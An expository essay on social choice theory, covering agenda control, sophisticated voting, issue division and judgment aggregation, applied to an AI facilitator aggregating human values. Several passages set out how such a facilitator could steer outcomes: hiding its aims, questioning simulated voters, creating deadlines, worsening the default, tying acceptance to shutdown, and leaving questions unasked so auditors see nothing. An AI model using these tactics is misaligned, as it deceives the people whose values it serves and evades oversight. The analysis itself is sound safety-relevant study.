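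For most other populations in two or more dimensions, the yolk does not shrink. If a third of the population sits at each corner of a triangle, r stays close to the radius of the inscribed circle no matter how many people vote. Eight billion people split equally among A's, B's and C's ideal points would follow the same five-vote path as A, B and C. Tovey warns against concluding that large numbers make chaos disappear, because small committees make many real decisions and some real populations are not centered, such as the US Congress of the 1960s, which had a triangular pattern. The yolk could also be large if the voters were a handful of considerations within one mind.

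Another problem is that when voters form two camps, a pull toward the center of the yolk may not lead to compromise. Miller plots 435 ideal points in two clusters of 218 and 217, much like a recent US House of Representatives. The yolk is far larger than for an unclustered group of the same size, and it sits against the inner edge of the larger cluster instead of midway between the two. If one member changed sides, the yolk would jump to the other cluster.

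Even so, a slightly stricter voting rule would restore stability in both of Miller's examples. A simple majority of the 435 voters is 218. If a proposal needed 230 votes to win, some option would be unbeaten whether or not the ideal points were clustered.

Anyone using r to judge a facilitator's power would need to calculate it carefully, because a common shortcut can give too small a circle. The shortcut checks only the median lines that pass through two or more ideal points. *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* (Hu and Bailey, 2024) shows that with an odd number of voters in two dimensions, the true radius is at most twice the shortcut's figure.

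### Is majority rule arbitrary?

William Riker took the chaos results to describe politics itself. According to Nurmi's *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession* (1983), Riker held that disequilibrium, strategic voting and agenda manipulation are pervasive and determine how politics changes. Institutions provide some order, but Riker described them in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1982) as "congealed tastes" that were "unstable constants".

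Riker and others also argued against the idea of a general will, using results from social choice theory such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *The General Will and Social Choice Theory* (1992) reports their conclusion that the general will is both dangerous and "intellectually absurd", and replies that this conclusion is premature. Their argument would threaten an extrapolated volition in the same way if the AI built it from pairwise majority votes. If a different agenda would have produced a different volition, it is hard to call either one what humanity wants.

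The opposing view is older than McKelvey's theorem. Tullock's *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem* (1967) has a section on the "unimportance of the paradox". Feld, Grofman and Miller credit Tullock with conjecturing that the median lines of a large group would nearly meet in a small central region, which would keep outcomes there. Miller's simulations support this conjecture when voters aren't clustered. With 435 such voters, the options that beat a distant default form a nearly perfect circle, as they would if a Condorcet winner existed.

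Grofman and Scott Feld examined elections in which voters had ranked the candidates, and found a Condorcet winner in every one. Grofman also cites studies in which a single left-right dimension accounts for about 85 percent of the voting patterns in the US Congress. He expects most outcomes to be fairly central and stable, at least in two or three dimensions. He argues that even a devilish agenda setter could not necessarily take a group to a remote outcome "in our lifetime".

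This is good evidence against Riker's picture of elections and legislatures, but weaker evidence about an AI facilitator. The elections offered voters a short list of candidates instead of a value space. Grofman attributes the single dimension in Congress partly to competition between two parties, and an AI asking people about their values might have no competitor. His point about lifetimes also assumes that the voters are human and only as patient as humans are.

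The pull to the center also leaves part of Riker's objection unanswered. The limits that Feld and colleagues proved restrict how far from the center the setter can take a group, but they do not determine which of the more central outcomes the group gets. From a default as bad as (5, 5), those outcomes include every voter's ideal point.

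## When those who answer foresee the later questions

The agendas in the last two sections work on voters who compare the two options in front of them without considering later votes. Voters who know how the process will continue can vote differently, and since the 1980s many political scientists have held that this foresight greatly reduces an agenda setter's power. It does under some procedures, but it protects voters much less if the setter can choose each question after seeing the previous answer, as an AI running an extrapolation probably could.

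### Reasoning back from the last vote

In *sophisticated voting*, voters choose between each pair of options by comparing the final outcomes each choice would lead to. They work these out by backward induction, starting from the last vote, where everyone votes sincerely because no votes follow. Once voters know which option would win each possible last vote, they can treat the vote before it as a choice between final outcomes, and so on back to the first.

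Suppose Ada, Bo and Cem start with preserving the planets as the default. The facilitator announces two votes, the first between preserving the planets and studying them, and the second between the winner and settling them. In the second vote, settling would beat studying but lose to preserving, so a first vote for studying is in effect a vote for settling. Bo likes studying best but prefers preserving to settling, so Bo joins Cem in voting for preserving, and the default survives both votes. If everyone had voted sincerely, settling would have won.

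When voters foresee the later votes, the facilitator can still get the same result by swapping its two proposals. If it proposes settling first and studying second, voters know that the default, if kept in the first vote, would lose to studying in the second. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between settling and studying, and Ada and Cem choose settling, although Cem likes preserving best.

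Sophisticated voting can be hard to defend in public. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, discuss the Powell amendment, which came before the US House of Representatives in the 1950s. The bill would have given federal money to local public schools, and the amendment denied that money to segregated schools. In their account, the bill would have passed without the amendment but lost with it. Members who favored both the funding and the amendment therefore had a reason to vote against the amendment, but would have struggled to explain that vote to their constituents. Some opponents of any funding may have voted for the amendment and then against the amended bill.

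### What a fixed agenda can reach

On a *fixed agenda*, the setter commits to every proposal and its place in the order before the first vote. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (Shepsle and Weingast 1984) shows that under majority rule, when everyone acts strategically, the setter of a fixed agenda can obtain only options that the default does not cover.

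Sophisticated voters abandon a default they prefer only if keeping it would lead to something worse. To win such a vote, the setter needs a threat, an option that would later beat the default. A fixed agenda includes the vote on the threat whether or not the group has already adopted the setter's target, so the target must also beat the threat. If the default covers the target, everything that beats the default also beats the target, so no option can serve as the threat. Adding proposals does not help, because the same argument applies to whatever final outcome would replace the default.

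Feld and colleagues combine this with their limit of 2r per vote. Suppose the target is more than 4r further from the center of the yolk than the default is. Anything that beats the default is at most 2r further out than the default. It is therefore more than 2r closer to the center than the target is, so it also beats the target. This means that the default covers the target.

For voters A, B and C, 4r is about 4.7, and the default (1, 1) is 0.2 from the center. The facilitator's goal of (−5, −1) is 6.5 from the center. Six votes took sincere voters to that goal, but no fixed agenda could take sophisticated voters there.

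Covering also limits outcomes when no single agent controls the agenda. In McKelvey's *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* (1986), the uncovered set (the options that no other option covers) contains the outcomes of two-candidate competition, of cooperation in small committees, and of sophisticated voting on an agenda that emerges from the legislative process itself. Banks's *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (1985) showed that sophisticated voting can rule out even some uncovered options. Dutta and colleagues found that outcomes stay within Banks's smaller set if voters can keep adding proposals until nobody gains by adding another. Majority rule looks far more orderly in this work than in McKelvey's 1976 theorem.

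### Four options and three voters

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows how much the outcome depends on the procedure. The facilitator in the example has its own preferences but no vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
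| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z, the facilitator's last choice. Since y beats z, x beats y and w beats x, sincere voters would accept y, x and w in turn. They would end at w, the facilitator's favorite, although all three prefer z to w.

On a fixed agenda, foresight prevents this. Only y beats z, and y also beats w, so z covers w. The best outcome the facilitator can get is x, by proposing x first and y second. If x passes, it then beats y, and if x fails, y beats z. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 choose x.

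This protection disappears if the first proposal to pass ends the voting. The facilitator can then announce w, x and y, in that order. If the vote on y ever took place, y would beat z. Rejecting x would therefore mean getting y, so x would pass. Rejecting w would mean getting x, so voters 1 and 3 accept w in the first vote. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that earlier work on strategic voters had assumed agendas in which each winner meets the next proposal, and that setters have more influence when other types of agenda common in parliamentary practice are allowed.

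### Choosing each question after the last answer

Under *real-time agenda control*, the setter chooses each proposal after seeing how the earlier votes went. This gives the setter more freedom but rules out some threats, because voters know the setter will not make a proposal that no longer serves its interests. Ali and colleagues asked which effect is stronger.

Their model has a fixed number of rounds, and everyone knows that number. In each round, the facilitator proposes an option against the current default, and the winner becomes the new default. The default after the last round is the final outcome. All the players know one another's preferences, including the facilitator's.

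With one round left, the facilitator proposes its favorite among the options that beat the default. This gives the first column of results below, and backward induction gives the others.

| Current default | Final outcome with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

Suppose two rounds are left, the default is z, and the facilitator proposes y. If the voters refuse, the last round will give them y anyway. If they accept, the last round will take them from y to x. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so the proposal passes. With three rounds left, refusing y leads to x and accepting it leads to w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so the process ends at w.

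The facilitator makes the same three proposals that it would make to sincere voters, who would form a different majority for each one. With foresight, voters 1 and 3 pass all three, because every vote is a choice between ending at w and ending at x. In the first round, voter 1 even votes to replace their first choice, z, with their last choice, y.

Voters 1 and 3 would both be better off if they agreed to reject every proposal and keep z. But if they reached the last round, the facilitator would propose y, voter 3's favorite, and voter 3 would gain by breaking the agreement. Ali and colleagues leave open how much voting blocs could protect voters from an agenda setter who plays them off against each other.

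The facilitator can also skip the intermediate steps and propose w immediately. If the voters refuse, the two remaining rounds will take them to x, so voters 1 and 3 accept. An auditor could detect the path through the triangle by its wild swings, but here the record would show only a single vote, in which w defeated z by two to one. The auditor might reasonably conclude that most voters preferred w, when none did.

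### Proof by repeated improvement

The general result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. A choice problem is *manipulable* if, for every option except the setter's favorite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. The four-option example is manipulable because w improves on x in this sense, x on y, and y on z.

For any option *p*, let φ(*p*) be the setter's favorite among *p* itself and all the options that beat *p*. Let φᵀ(*p*) be the result of taking this step *T* times. If the list of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, then *T* rounds starting from *p* always end at φᵀ(*p*). The proof is by induction:

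1. With one round left, the setter proposes φ(*p*) and it passes, or the setter leaves *p* in place if nothing better can pass.
2. Suppose the claim holds for *T* − 1 rounds. If voters reject the first of *T* proposals, they will end at *q* = φᵀ⁻¹(*p*).
3. A proposal that would change this result passes only if it leads to an outcome that beats *q*. The setter's favorite among those outcomes and *q* itself is φ(*q*), which is φᵀ(*p*).
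4. The setter can get it by proposing φ(*p*), because *T* − 1 further steps from there also lead to φᵀ(*p*).

Every step that changes the outcome makes the setter better off, so the sequence can never return to an earlier option. With *N* options, it must stop after at most *N* − 1 steps. If the problem is manipulable, it can stop only at the setter's favorite. Otherwise, some other option has no improvement, and a group that starts there stays there.

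Such an option can also stop the setter from reaching its favorite from other defaults. In a variant by Ali and colleagues, x beats both w and z, and w beats y, as would happen if voter 3 instead ranked the options x, w, y, z. No option now improves on x. Voters know that if z were still the default in the last round, the facilitator would propose x and win. No majority will give up x for w, so the process ends at x regardless of the number of rounds.

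In this variant, the facilitator would do better if it could commit to a fixed agenda of w followed by y. Rejecting w would then lead to y, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w to y. With real-time control, the facilitator can't credibly threaten to propose y, because once the voters had rejected w, it would rather propose x.

### When the condition holds

In a value space with Euclidean preferences, manipulability depends mainly on the number of dimensions. In one dimension, the median voter and the setter want to move in opposite directions from any option between their ideal points, so no such option can be improved. In two dimensions, manipulability fails whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the smallest convex region that contains the voters' ideal points.

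The online appendix by Ali and colleagues works through a case like the triangle. Suppose the current option lies on the line between A's ideal point and the facilitator's goal of (−5, −1). A and the facilitator want to move in opposite directions along this line, so no proposal can please both. B and C could outvote A, but any change they both want moves the outcome partly in A's direction and so away from the facilitator's goal. If the voters look ahead from a default of (1, 1), three rounds move the outcome to about (−1.2, −0.2), which is 3.9 units from the facilitator's goal. Further rounds bring it no closer.

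With three or more dimensions, the condition almost always holds. The moves at right angles to the line from the current option to the setter's ideal point form a plane. A short move of length *h* within this plane adds only *h*² to the setter's squared distance from its ideal point. A majority of voters will favor at least one such move unless their preferences within the plane balance as Plott's condition requires. That balance would put the setter's ideal point and those of three voters on a single plane, which almost never happens by chance. Tilting the move slightly toward the setter's ideal point keeps the majority and gives the setter a gain larger than *h*².

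This result holds even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter's ideal point is far from all of theirs. Near-agreement would protect the voters on a fixed agenda, because it makes the yolk small, and therefore 4r too. With real-time control, the setter can still get close to its ideal point when the yolk is small, but it needs more rounds.

A short list of options is less predictable, since the condition holds for some combinations of preferences but not others. If a list of 1,024 outcomes satisfied it, 1,023 rounds would always be enough. In a continuous space, the setter can get as close as it likes to its favorite in a finite number of rounds.

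The setter needs far fewer rounds if it can combine proposals with side payments. Any choice problem then becomes manipulable, because whenever some voter still has something to lose, the setter can take it and share it with everyone else. This works under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto. If a proposal needs *q* of *n* votes, the number of rounds that guarantees the setter its favorite is

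*n*/(*n* − *q*), rounded up.

Three rounds are enough for any majority requirement up to two-thirds, and ten are enough for nine-tenths. So although a supermajority rule can restore stability in an ordinary value space, it only delays a setter who can redistribute something everybody wants. An AI that decided how to divide the resources of other planets could attach a share of them to any value question. Yudkowsky's coherence condition might hold up better because it lets strong disagreement block an action, much like a veto.

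The setter uses payments mostly to put pressure on voters, and in the end need not pay anyone. Suppose three voters hold 5, 3 and 2 units of some resource and the setter holds none. With three rounds, the setter can take the 5, then the 3, then the 2. In every vote, the two voters with the larger holdings foresee that they will end with nothing whether they accept or refuse, so they have no reason to resist. This result depends on how voters break ties. Ali and colleagues assume that a voter indifferent between two final outcomes always breaks the tie the same way. They also construct an equilibrium with erratic tie-breaking in which the last voter keeps the 2.

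Ali and colleagues cite studies by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler as evidence that agenda power matters in practice. Berry and Fowler found that chairs of US congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy. The finding fits the model, but it does not show that chairs get their influence by adapting proposals to foresighted voters.

### Deadlines and endless reconsideration

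The last round matters because it lets the setter make a final offer. Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, study committees without a deadline, in which bargaining ends only when nobody can or will amend the default. Ali and colleagues apply this rule to their original four options:

- From w, the facilitator makes no further change.
- From x, it proposes w, which passes.
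- From y, it can make no progress. Voters know that x would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w.
- From z, it proposes y, which passes and then stands.

The facilitator therefore gets only y, its third choice, instead of w. It could win a vote for x over y if it could promise to stop at x, but nobody would believe the promise unless there were a deadline.

Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, found that when a proposer can reopen a decision that has already passed, voters have a selfish reason to protect each other. In one of their examples, three legislators divide ten dollars, the first makes all the proposals, and the default is (3, 3, 4). Anyone who is indifferent votes yes. If the first proposal to pass were final, the proposer would suggest (7, 3, 0), and the second legislator, who loses nothing, would agree. But if the proposer will probably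 get another chance, the second legislator has to refuse, because after (7, 3, 0) the third legislator would have nothing left to lose and would accept (10, 0, 0). The result is (4, 3, 3), and Diermeier and Fong conclude that the proposer would be better off without the power to reconsider.

Ali and colleagues prove two results for finite lists without ties. An additional round never hurts the setter as long as the number of rounds is finite and known, and an endless process is never better for the setter than a single round. An endless process can be worse, as in the four-option example with a default of y, where one round gives the facilitator x and two rounds give w, but endless rounds leave the outcome at y. A setter may therefore gain from creating a deadline, for example by provoking a crisis or tying the question to another decision that has a fixed date.

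An uncertain deadline stops protecting voters if it becomes known early enough for the setter to regain its power. Three rounds' notice is enough if side payments are possible and a proposal needs no more than two-thirds of the votes.

### Adaptive questions and a stopping point

An extrapolation could easily have both features that make the setter so powerful in this model. The natural way to find out what someone values is to ask follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers, which gives the facilitator real-time control. The questions also have to stop before the AI can act on the result. A fixed computing budget, a launch date or an irreversible action would serve as a deadline. For example, if the AI settles a planet that people might have preferred to leave untouched, they cannot restore it by reopening the question. An AI whose decisions all stayed open to revision would be closer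 to the process that Diermeier and Fong describe.

Extrapolated voters might look further ahead than ordinary people, since by definition they know more and have reflected longer. But they could foresee the later questions only if they knew what the facilitator wanted and how the other voters would respond. If the facilitator hid its aims, or questioned simulated people who did not know that more questions were coming, the voters would in effect be sincere.

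In the original four-option example, the facilitator would not need to know which kind of voter it faced, since the same three proposals work on both. Voters who look only part of the way ahead are a harder case. Ali and colleagues suspect that the outcome would depend on how their foresight is limited and whether all voters share the same limits.

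## Dividing questions, adding dimensions and withholding options

To lead voters around a majority cycle, an agenda setter needs proposals that change several dimensions at once. Voting on one dimension at a time prevents these cycles if voters have Euclidean preferences, but it gives a new power to whoever decides what the dimensions are. A facilitator can also gain by adding a dimension that nobody was voting on, or by refusing to put a popular option to the vote.

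### Voting on one dimension at a time

Suppose A, B and C, the three voters in the triangle, vote first on extra risk and then on extra weight for animals. A and C want no extra risk and B wants 4 units, so the median, 0, beats every other level. A and B want no extra weight for animals and C wants 4 units, so 0 wins again. The result is (0, 0), regardless of the default or the order of the questions.

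This result is stable only because the group has to divide every proposal. B and C both prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0), and together they are a majority. But dividing (1, 1) turns it into a proposal for more risk, which only B supports, and a proposal for more weight on animals, which only C supports, so both fail.

Gerald Kramer in 1972 and Kenneth Shepsle in 1979 independently worked out what stability means under such a rule. *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* (De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso, 2010) explains that a package is stable if its value on each dimension is the majority's choice given its values on all the others. Shepsle showed that stable packages exist under quite general conditions. Legislatures come close to this when each committee has its own subject and amendments must stick to that subject.

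Kadane (1972), in *On Division of the Question*, studied voters with *separable* preferences, meaning that what they want on one issue does not depend on how the group settles the others. He showed that the package combining the majority's choice on each issue is the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise belongs to the cycle whose members beat everything outside it. When the chair automatically divides every amendment, no amendment can defeat this package, and a series of successful amendments leads to it from any starting point.

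However, everyone may dislike the stable package. In Kadane's example, three voters consider three measures, each of which takes a dollar from one voter and gives thirty cents to each of the other two. Every measure passes by two votes to one, so each voter pays a dollar, gets back sixty cents, and would rather have rejected all three. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, a widely used manual of meeting procedure, a motion is divided only if a member asks, and nobody here would want to divide a motion to reject all three. A facilitator that divided every motion automatically would prevent the voters from rejecting the measures together.

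Dividing a package can also help its contents pass. Kadane lists nine US states where voters considered constitutional revisions between 1967 and 1969. Five states submitted a single package, and all five packages failed. The other four submitted a total of 37 separate parts, and 35 passed. Kadane's explanation is that most voters favored reform but a few strongly opposed each provision, and a single package united these opponents. Nine states is a small sample, and the packages may have differed in other ways, but experts on state constitutions were already recommending dividing revisions into parts. In the triangle, division has the opposite effect, because B and C can pass a package whose two parts would each fail alone.

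### Who draws the dimensions

Instead of asking about risk and animals separately, the facilitator could ask how much the society should change in total, x + y, and how far the change should favor risk over animals, x − y. Each voter's ideal point implies an answer to all four questions.

| Question | A | B | C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra risk, x | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra weight on animals, y | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
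| Total change, x + y | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk minus animals, x − y | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The first two questions lead to (0, 0), which is exactly what A wants. The last two lead to (2, 2), halfway between B and C. Each pair of questions covers the whole value space and sounds reasonable, and neither outcome requires anyone to vote dishonestly or overlook anything.

*Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate* (Feld and Grofman 1988) illustrates the problem with a university department that is hiring. Its members could first settle how senior the new colleague should be and then choose between theorists and empiricists. Or they could first settle political orientation and then choose between applied work and "big" questions. If the second pair of dimensions is roughly the first pair turned by 45 degrees, the two procedures may lead to different hires. Feld and Grofman suspect that some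 of the haggling over procedure in faculty meetings happens because members are dimly aware of this.

Data on people's preferences cannot determine which dimensions are the right ones. Researchers often find that one or two dimensions account for nearly all the differences in people's preferences, but when there are two, any rotation of them fits the data equally well. An AI that inferred the dimensions of human values from people's answers would therefore have to choose a rotation on other grounds.

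The facilitator's choice of dimensions has limited effect, though. A vote on one dimension puts the result on a median line at right angles to that dimension. Two votes on perpendicular dimensions therefore put it where two perpendicular median lines cross. Every median line meets the yolk, so neither line is more than r from the center. By Pythagoras, the distance from the center to the crossing point is at most

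√(r² + r²) = r√2

In the triangle this limit is about 1.66 units. The point (0, 0) is exactly that far from the center, because both of its median lines are sides of the triangle and just touch the yolk. The point (2, 2) is 1.17 units from the center. The facilitator's goal of (−5, −1) is far beyond the limit, so no choice of perpendicular dimensions can produce it.

Feld and Grofman also describe exactly which results are possible for three voters. Two perpendicular lines, each through one of two fixed points, always meet on the circle whose diameter joins those points, so the results lie on arcs of three such circles, inside the triangle. With A, B and C, the possible results form two arcs from (0, 0) to (2, 2), one bulging toward B and the other toward C.

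Letting the group choose the dimensions by majority vote would not help. Three of the results on these arcs are approximately (1.67, 0.90), (1.00, 1.73) and (1.79, 1.11). The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, so a vote on how to divide the question could cycle too. Feld and Grofman conjecture that such cycles always arise when there is no Condorcet winner, for any number of voters and dimensions.

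They nevertheless regard voting on one issue at a time as a good procedure, because it finds the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives a fairly central result that looks justified. They add that participants may do better to tolerate the effect of the chosen dimensions than to fight it. This advice is reasonable for a large group whose ideal points are spread evenly around a center, since r is then small. It is less convincing for a population with three separate camps, or for a value space with many dimensions. In *m* dimensions the limit is r√*m*, which reaches 4r at sixteen dimensions and about 5.5r at thirty.

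### Questions that depend on each other

The limit of r√2 assumes that the dimensions are perpendicular. If they meet at a smaller angle θ, the limit becomes r/sin(θ/2), which is 2r at 60 degrees and grows without bound as θ approaches zero. A facilitator could easily choose such dimensions without anyone noticing.

Suppose it asks A, B and C about the weight on animals and about total change, on separate ballots. The medians are 0 and 4, so the result is no extra weight on animals and 4 units of change, all of which must be extra risk. This is B's ideal point, (4, 0). C voted for 4 units of change hoping they would go to animals, and so helped bring about the ideal point that C likes least of the three.

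The same two questions can produce two further results if the voters answer them one at a time, knowing the earlier result, depending on which question comes first. If they first fix the weight on animals at 0, C no longer wants further change, and the group ends at (0, 0). If they first fix total change at 4, A prefers to divide it equally, which is also the median preference, and the group ends at (2, 2).

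The order matters here only because C's preferences are not separable, meaning that what C wants on one question depends on the answer to the other. Real value questions are often linked like this, and a limited budget can link them even when people's preferences are separable. *A Correction in Elementary Public Choice Geometry* argues that this makes voting issue by issue less effective than the standard diagrams suggest. The same would hold for any civilization that had to pursue its values with limited resources.

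According to *A problem with referendums*, when voters with linked preferences decide each question on a separate ballot, they may choose a combination that would lose to every other, or even one that everyone ranks last. Voting on the questions in sequence prevents these worst cases, but somebody must then choose the sequence. A facilitator's designers who took this route would be accepting a greater risk of agenda control.

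Voters who look ahead have another reason to care about the order. De Donder and colleagues consider a community that must choose the type and quantity of a public good. The majority's choice of type does not depend on the quantity, but its choice of quantity depends on the type. If people vote on quantity first, they reach the stable package that Kramer and Shepsle described. If they vote on type first, the type they choose affects which voter will be decisive on quantity, so some people may vote for a type that isn't their favorite.

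### Adding a dimension

Sometimes a majority is secure only because people are voting on a single dimension. Suppose the triangle's voters are deciding only about risk, and everyone assumes that animals will get no extra weight. A and C want no extra risk, so the group stays at 0, and B, who wants 4 units, can't win with any proposal.

B's best strategy is to bring up animals. C has always wanted more weight for them, but that made no difference while the vote was only about risk. If B now proposes (2.8, 1.2), C's squared distance falls from 16 to 15.68 and B's falls from 16 to 2.88, so the proposal passes two to one. B gets most of the extra risk it wanted, and C gets slightly less than a third of the extra weight it wanted for animals. A, who was winning when the vote was only about risk, now loses. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the group has voted on only one pair of options.

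Moves like this are examples of heresthetic, which Riker called "the dynamic manipulation of the conditions of choice" in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*. His 1986 book *The Art of Political Manipulation* describes how Warren Magnuson, a US senator, wanted to stop a shipment of nerve gas to the Pacific Northwest. Magnuson presented the vote as a question about the Senate's constitutional role in treaties, which won over senators who might not have minded the shipment itself. Feld and Grofman note that the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had argued earlier that the lines along which people divide largely determine which coalition wins.

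A rule against new dimensions would be hard to defend in an extrapolation. People who knew more and reflected longer would presumably notice differences between outcomes that they had overlooked, and finding these is part of the facilitator's job. If B's proposal made C realize that a policy on risk would also affect animals, C would be better informed. The facilitator's power comes from choosing which overlooked consideration to raise first, and from stopping once a majority supports the outcome it wants. Raising a third, equally relevant consideration might have brought A and C back together.

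### Take it or leave it

Even with one dimension and a Condorcet winner, an agenda setter can benefit from offering only one alternative to the default. Romer and Rosenthal analyzed this case for public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget makes a single proposal. If voters reject it, spending goes to a level already set by law.

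The same reasoning applies if voters have to decide how many of every ten lifeless planets people should settle. Suppose the median voter wants 5, the default is 1, and the facilitator would like to settle as many as possible. With Euclidean preferences, a proposal passes if the median voter prefers it to the default. The default is 4 away from what this voter wants, so the voter accepts anything less than 4 away on the other side, which means anything just short of 9. If the default is 4, the voter accepts only proposals just short of 6. In general, with the median at *m* and a default of *q* below it, the facilitator can get anything up to just short of

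2*m* − *q*

A majority would choose 5 over 8.9, but the facilitator never offers 5. The median voter can't get 5 by rejecting 8.9, since the only alternative is 1.

The worse the default, the more the setter can get. Romer and Rosenthal prove a version of this that does not require Euclidean preferences. If voters' preferences over spending are single-peaked and the default lies below the median, lowering the default never reduces the budget the setter can pass, and usually raises it. In their example, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one, and if the old bridge is bad enough, the department can pass a budget that every voter would like to cut.

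Voters may therefore be better off if an official can spend a moderate amount without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then no longer means going without the service. Romer and Rosenthal warned that making US government programs justify their budgets from zero might strengthen the agencies it was supposed to restrain. They suggested testing their theory in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval for budgets above a statutory amount, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916. They predicted that districts with a low statutory amount would spend more, other things equal, because voters who rejected the budget there risked leaving schools with almost no money. In 1978 they were only beginning to check this prediction.

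The model makes the strong assumptions that there is only one vote, everyone takes part, and the setter knows what the voters want. An AI with good simulations could learn what voters want more easily than a school superintendent could. A competing proposer would largely remove the setter's advantage, since they could offer 5 against the setter's 8.9.

The yolk's radius, r, does not measure this power. In one dimension r is zero, so no vote can take the group further from the median, but the facilitator can still get any outcome between 1 and 9. How much it can gain depends on how bad the default is.

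In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the default and the official cannot change it, but a facilitator might be able to. Suppose that people may approve or reject a finished extrapolation only as a whole, and that rejecting it means shutting the AI down. This vote rules out results that most people consider worse than having no such AI. But if people expect the AI to cure diseases and prevent wars, the default is very bad by comparison, and they may accept an extrapolation that differs greatly from what they would have chosen. The facilitator could weaken their position further by delaying the final vote until they depended on the AI.

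### Questions nobody asks

If the default had been 7 planets instead of 1, the facilitator could not have won a majority for any higher number. It would then do best to propose nothing and keep the 7, although a majority would prefer 5. The facilitator can also withhold a proposal on just one dimension of a larger choice. From the triangle's default of (1, 1), A and B would vote to remove the extra weight on animals. If the facilitator prefers to keep that weight, it can ask about risk alone.

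*Questions as cognitive filters* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2025) models what a decision-maker considers relevant by grouping together all outcomes that differ only in irrelevant respects. The paper is about people who deliberate with one another, but the same grouping shows what a facilitator's questions leave open. In the earlier example, 1,024 possible futures differ in ten yes-or-no matters. If the facilitator asks about only seven of these matters, the answers narrow the futures to a group of eight but cannot choose among them. The default or the facilitator then settles the remaining three matters.

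An auditor will not find this kind of influence in the record of votes, because every answer may be honest and every majority real. The auditor would also need a list of the questions the facilitator could have asked, which somebody would have to draw up.

Political scientists have argued about a similar difficulty since the 1960s, when Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a "second face of power". They objected that researchers who study only actual decisions miss the power to confine decisions to safe issues. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) replied that their account failed to distinguish between someone secretly keeping an issue off the agenda and a community's established habits and institutions favoring some issues over others without anyone intending it.

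In an extrapolation, a facilitator might leave out the question of whether people may copy their own minds because it expects an answer it does not want, or because the people whose values it learned from had hardly ever discussed it. Checking the facilitator for hidden aims could reveal the first problem but not the second. In either case the default would stand, and if the AI acted on it, the voters might never learn that they had had a choice.

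## When earlier answers settle later ones

So far, the agenda setter has asked voters to choose between outcomes or to pick a level on some dimension. But people often discuss values by accepting or rejecting statements, and accepting some statements commits them to others. Someone who agrees that all suffering matters and that fish suffer is committed to the view that the suffering of fish matters. A facilitator that treats accepted answers as binding can therefore settle a question by asking others first, even if most voters would have answered that question the other way.

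### Three questions in six orders

*Judgment aggregation* is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to logically linked questions into one consistent set. The simplest method is a majority vote on each question.

Suppose Ada, Bo and Cem are considering two freedoms for a future society: to live as long as one likes (p), and to have as many children as one likes (q). Ada would grant both. Bo and Cem think a society with both would run out of room, so Bo would limit families and Cem would limit lifespans.

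| | Unlimited lifespans (p) | Unlimited children (q) | Both (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Bo | yes | no | no |
| Cem | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. In the 1980s, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox.

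An AI can't act on contradictory answers, so it needs a way to resolve them. List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studied a rule under which earlier decisions constrain later ones. If the answers accepted so far imply an answer to the next question, that answer stands, whatever the majority thinks. Otherwise the majority decides. The three questions can come in six orders:

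| Order | The majority decides | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, both | yes to p, yes to q | yes to both | both freedoms |
| q, p, both | yes to q, yes to p | yes to both | both freedoms |
| p, both, q | yes to p, no to both | no to q | unlimited lifespans only |
| both, p, q | no to both, yes to p | no to q | unlimited lifespans only |
| q, both, p | yes to q, no to both | no to p | unlimited children only |
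| both, q, p | no to both, yes to q | no to p | unlimited children only |

The result is *path-dependent*, meaning that it depends on the order of the questions. The six possible orders lead to three results, two orders for each, and each result is exactly what one of the three people wanted. The answer to the last question always goes against the majority. A facilitator that agrees with Bo can get Bo's result just by leaving the question about children until the end, and it might never ask that question, since the earlier answers already settle it.

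Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, note that order effects in pairwise votes are a special case of this, because each comparison is a proposition. In the majority cycle over lifeless planets, any two of the majority's answers rule out the third. If earlier answers are binding, the first two settle the third, so the facilitator no longer has to stop after two votes to keep the result it wants.

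### When the order matters

List's condition uses the answers that voters would give to each question on its own. For any proposition, one order leads to its acceptance and another to its rejection if and only if those answers include

- a consistent set that implies the proposition, and
- another consistent set that implies its negation.

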